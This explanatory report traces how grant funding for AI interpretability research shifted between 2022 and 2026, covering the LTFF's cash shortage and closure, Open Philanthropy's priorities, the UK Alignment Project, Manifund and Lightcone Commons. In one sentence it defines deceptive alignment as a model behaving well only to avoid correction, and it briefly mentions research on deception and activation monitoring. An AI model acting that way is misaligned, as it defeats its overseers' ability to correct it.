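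## Why did funders become more selective about interpretability, and who pays now?

Interpretability stipends became harder to get after 2022 for two reasons. First, money ran short while applications kept rising, which hurt applicants in every subject the LTFF supported. Later, the fund raised its bar for mechanistic interpretability in particular because it thought other funders and employers were now paying for more of this research.

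### The cash shortage of 2023

Applications to the LTFF rose from an average of 35 a month in the second half of 2021 to 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023, Bergal and colleagues reported. The number of grants the fund made also rose, from 34 in 2020 to 263 in the year to March 2023, according to abergal.

After FTX collapsed, the remaining funders had more projects to choose from. Open Philanthropy partly paused new funding commitments for work on the long-term future, set a higher bar, and checked its previous 18 months of grants against that bar. Its best estimate was that 55% of that grantmaking would have qualified, though it did not think the other 45% had been bad grants. Other donors had less to give, and more people were asking for money.

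On 3 July 2023 the LTFF had $992,870 in reserves, enough for about one month at that spring's rate of roughly $1 million a month. It paused about the lowest-rated 40% of the grants above its bar, so some applicants who had passed its evaluation had still not been funded.

The fund also wanted more independence from Open Philanthropy, its largest donor. To ease the change, Open Philanthropy offered to add $2 for every $1 that small donors gave over six months, up to $3.5 million. If that limit applied only to Open Philanthropy's share, small donors had to give $1.75 million to get the full match, and the fund would receive $5.25 million in total, or about five months' spending.

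Donors used up the whole match. By then the Long-Term Future Fund had raised its bar several more times, to a peak around September 2023. It later lowered the bar to roughly its early 2023 level, so whether an application succeeded could depend on its timing. A proposal that scored 2.7 would have passed in earlier years but missed the fund's threshold in August 2023. The grant lists are consistent with this account. They show one interpretability grant in September and nine in October, some of which may have been on hold.

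The table compares the fund's two reporting periods. A desk rejection is an application that the fund turns down without a full evaluation.

| | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate, excluding desk rejections | 50.0% | 23.7% |
| Acceptance rate, including desk rejections | 37.4% | 19.3% |
| Grants paid per month | 20 | 13 |
| Average grant paid | $37,000 | $38,000 |

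The fund made fewer grants but did not make them smaller, which suggests it did not adopt Oliver Habryka's idea of cutting stipends.

The smaller budget explains only part of the fall in the acceptance rate. Approvals dropped from about 20 a month to about 14, but the number of applications the fund fully evaluated also rose, from about 41 a month (estimated from the first period's acceptance rate) to about 61. Even if the fund had kept approving 20 a month, the rate would have fallen to about a third.

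Interpretability did better than most subjects during the shortage, since the LTFF recommended more money for it each month while recommending less overall. Interpretability applicants may still have faced worse odds than before, because more of them may have applied.

### A higher bar for mechanistic interpretability

At some point between the spring of 2023 and the middle of 2024, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) announced that it would judge mechanistic interpretability more strictly. It explained that this research was "now less neglected" by other funders and employers, largely because of recent advances, some of them by its own grantees. It also wanted to encourage technical safety research on other subjects. Linchuan Zhang called the change "mild/moderate" and said the fund was still broadly optimistic about interpretability.

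A funder might become more selective even if the research is as good as ever, because somebody else is now more likely to pay for it. Suppose a stipend would do 10 units of good, and there is a 20% chance that somebody else would pay for the work if the fund refused. The fund's money then adds 8 units on average. If that chance rises to 50%, the money adds only 5 units, and the work would have to do 60% more good, or 16 units, for the grant to add as much as before.

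This reasoning applies best to people whom a lab or another funder would support, and less well to newcomers. Anthropic hired Hoagy Cunningham after his work on a well-known paper, but someone who hasn't yet had six months to write one can't count on similar interest from employers or funders. A higher bar for grants mostly excludes borderline applicants, who probably had the fewest alternatives.

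The case for a modest change was good, though, because interpretability was unusually easy to enter. Lawrence Chan argued in *What I would do if I wasn't at ARC Evals* that it had become so popular partly because Neel Nanda, Callum McDougall and others had published many concrete project ideas and introductions. Chan, a part-time guest manager at the LTFF, could not name a similar list for research on deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only to avoid correction. Some newcomers had probably chosen interpretability because they could see how to start, and slightly stricter funding standards might lead them to consider other research areas.

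Doubts about SAEs probably had little to do with the decision, since Google DeepMind published its negative results only in 2025. The LTFF also continued to fund interpretability. Longterm Wiki's *4-months stipend to apply mechanistic interpretability to a real-world application, hallucinations* records a $60,000 grant in July 2024 to Javier Ferrando Monsonís and Oscar Balcells Obeso for work on hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up. If they split the grant equally, each received $7,500 a month, slightly more than the median stipend.

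### Open Philanthropy's 2025 priorities

In early 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical safety research in 21 areas. It planned to give $40 million, with substantially more available if the applications were good enough. Applicants started with a 300-word expression of interest. If a tenth of the planned money went to interpretability, that $4 million would exceed the broad total of $3.8 million for 2022 to 2024.

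Open Philanthropy marked eight of 21 areas as favourites and two as having a high bar. Seven of the 21 came under "model transparency", and only one of those was a favourite.

| Area | Priority | What Open Philanthropy wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Applications of white-box techniques | Favourite | Use a model's internals to do something useful on a realistic task |
| Activation monitoring | Ordinary | Test whether probes can catch a model acting harmfully |
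| Finding feature representations | Ordinary | Find features, especially by methods other than SAEs |
| Toy models | Ordinary | Build small models that capture the difficulties of large ones |
| Interpretability benchmarks | Ordinary | Set standard tasks for comparing methods |
| Externalizing reasoning | Ordinary | Train models to do more of their reasoning in written text |
| More transparent architectures | High bar | Design language models that are easier to understand |

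Another group also favoured work that relied on a model's internals, in which researchers would estimate the probability of a harmful output too rare to find by trying many inputs.

Open Philanthropy favoured practical applications because interpretability had found few real-world uses and had seldom outperformed methods that ignore a model's internals. It was still willing to fund more basic research, but applicants who could show a practical benefit had an advantage. Joseph Bloom's 2023 plan to look for circuits in a small decision transformer would have fitted best under toy models, a category Open Philanthropy did not favour.

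Leading researchers were moving in the same direction. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team described giving up ambitious reverse-engineering to work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well. The team now measured its progress on test tasks and urged other researchers to do the same. It also found that interpretability skills carried over to important problems outside the field. People with these skills may therefore win grants for other safety research, which a count based on the word "interpretability" would miss.

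### Governments, investors and companies

The UK AI Security Institute, where Bloom now works, leads a larger programme called the Alignment Project. It began in July 2025 with just over £15 million from governments, companies and charities. According to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, new contributions have raised the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Anthropic and Microsoft are also funders.

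The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and then had expert reviewers and a board assess the full proposals. It made 60 awards, so fewer than 8% of applications succeeded. The £27 million funds the whole programme, and more rounds will follow, so dividing it by 60 would overstate the typical award.

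The awards cover subjects from mathematics to economics and cognitive science. The institute described three in detail: one to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio; one to economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere; and one to Stanford researchers who want to make training more predictable. LawZero hopes to make an AI system's reasoning easier to inspect, but none of the three projects is mainly about finding features or circuits in a trained network. All three teams had an institution behind them, unlike a newcomer applying alone.

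In April 2025, investors put $50 million into Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, in a single round, about 13 times the total for interpretability in the public grant lists from 2022 to 2024. Goodfire can use the money to hire researchers who might once have needed a stipend, but those researchers have to work on what the company needs.

Some companies also support outside researchers. Martian offers grants and prizes for interpretability papers, judging them by how much progress they could make on problems it considers central. One such problem is the lack of shared benchmarks. Martian says researchers often compare their methods only with other interpretability methods or judge them on hand-picked examples.

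Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service, to people doing safety research on models that anyone can download. Bloom wanted something like this in 2023, when he already had grants to live on. Credits don't cover living expenses, so they are most useful to someone who already has a salary, a fellowship or savings.

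### Manifund's small sums

Manifund still lets individual regrantors fund people directly, but little of its recent money has gone to interpretability. Its regrantors made 146 grants worth about $2.0 million between April 2025 and June 2026. Seven of them have titles that mention interpretability or one of its main software libraries:

| Purpose | Grants | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge funding for TransformerLens | 3 | $18,000 |
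| SAELens and other Decode Research projects | 1 | $7,000 |
| Interpretability of systems that combine vision, language and action | 1 | $7,000 |
| A workshop on interpretability for vision models | 1 | $2,000 |
| A student's trip to present interpretability research | 1 | $900 |

The seven grants total about $35,000, which is less than 2% of the money and less than the median stipend from 2022 to 2024. Some projects with other titles may also include interpretability. For example, Transluce received $40,000 for a project on overseeing AI.

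Nanda's choices changed too. His first three donations as a regrantor all went to SAE projects. In the latest period he gave about $450,000, of which only $22,000 went to projects with titles about interpretability. His largest grant was $200,000 to Forethought, which studies how society should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI. Nanda was still interested in interpretability, since he leads a team working on it at DeepMind. He may have thought other projects had more trouble finding money, which would match the LTFF's reasoning.

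Regrantors could still pay for a person's time. Joel Becker gave $32,000 for a three-month move into safety research and software engineering, and $38,000 listed as "general career support", but neither grant's title mentions interpretability.

### The end of the Long-Term Future Fund

The LTFF is closing. In EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, published in summer 2026, one of the managers explained that they were stepping back and thought donors had trusted them personally. Few others made grants for AI safety when the fund began in 2017, but several funders now run large programmes for technical research and career changes. The managers also had other work they considered more valuable.

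Grants to individuals were among those that created the most legal complications for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that now houses EA Funds. The manager had begun to take those complications into account when choosing which grants to consider. The LTFF's closure partly reflects the growth of other funding, but it also reflects how hard it can be for an institution to administer a grant as small as a $40,000 stipend.

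The fund had about $3.7 million left. About $0.9 million was to go to a new Transformative AI Fund led by Lowe Lundin, which individuals can apply to at any time without an introduction. The LTFF's managers planned to distribute the other $2.8 million themselves, mostly through a platform called Lightcone Commons.

Lightcone Commons has also replaced Lightspeed Grants. Habryka launched it in 2026 with software that he and others had developed for Lightspeed and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He expected the first round to distribute about $20 million, more than twice what the Survival and Flourishing Fund reported for Lightspeed in 2023. Jaan Tallinn offered $10 million if other donors matched it. Dustin Moskovitz planned to give about $5 million, and the LTFF about $2 million.

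People who want to fund the same project now split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving in the round, rather than equally. If one donor with $10 million and another with $2 million both want to fund a $60,000 stipend, the first pays $50,000 and the second $10,000. No donor or evaluator can block another's grant, so a researcher can still get funded by convincing one person.

Individuals can apply, and Lightcone will act as fiscal sponsor if their work counts as charitable. Habryka warned that sending money to people in India or Russia was close to impossible. Applicants may also wait longer than they typically did at the LTFF. The first round closed on 23 August 2026, with recommendations due around 23 October. Anyone who applied a day late would wait about five months, until around 23 January 2027, which is almost as long as a typical stipend lasts. For urgent cases, donors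 can give trusted people a budget to make grants immediately. If the project later wins money in a round, that money first repays whoever made the early grant.

By mid-November, Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* announced that the platform had decided its first grants. Many of the evaluators were familiar, including Habryka and Caleb Parikh, who had both judged applications at the LTFF. One commenter on the LTFF's closure expected many grants to go to the decision-makers' friends and former colleagues, which seemed unavoidable in such a small field but worth acknowledging.

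### A fellowship or a stipend?

In 2026 a newcomer to interpretability would probably find it easier to get a fellowship than a solo stipend. The LTFF, which funded most of the earlier stipends, has closed. Individuals can still apply to Manifund, Lightcone Commons and the Transformative AI Fund, but Manifund's recent interpretability grants are mostly too small to live on. Fellowships were more plentiful even before the LTFF closed. MATS had about 90 fellows across all its subjects in the summer of 2024 alone, while the LTFF's public lists show 62 interpretability grants in 28 months.

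Solo applicants also needed a stronger record by then. In March 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund had been willing to pay a mathematician to retrain. Its later, fictionalised list of borderline cases includes an applicant who asked for $60,000 to spend six months studying deception in language models. This applicant had published in major machine-learning venues and expanded a technical volunteering programme from 20 people to more than 150, but was at or just below the funding threshold.

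A fellowship also provides the mentor and colleagues many grantees lacked, but it is less suitable for someone who needs to work part-time, can't relocate or wants to pursue an idea no mentor shares. Stipends may now be more useful after a fellowship than instead of one, as they already were for many MATS scholars. For instance, in May 2026 Nanda gave $19,000 through Manifund to a project from the tenth MATS programme.

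People who want to start organisations have more funders to choose from. *Find funding fast*, an advertisement for a start-up programme, promises founders "vast torrents of funding" from Anthropic employees and the OpenAI Foundation. It also recommends BlueDot's Rapid Grants and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, one of the Alignment Project's backers, for their speed.

Much of this money depends on the value of AI companies. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked what would happen to safety funding if Anthropic, OpenAI and similar companies lost 80% of their value or revenue within two years. Lab employees and the OpenAI Foundation would have much less to give, and Chen suspected that Tallinn and Moskovitz had also invested heavily in AI. One commenter on a draft reported that Claude estimated a 10% chance of such a crash, which was lower than the commenter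 would have guessed. FTX's collapse removed one major funder and left others to make up part of the loss, but a crash in AI shares could hit most current donors at once. Another comment suggested that this might be less serious than it sounds, because safety funding could be worth much less if AI had stalled.
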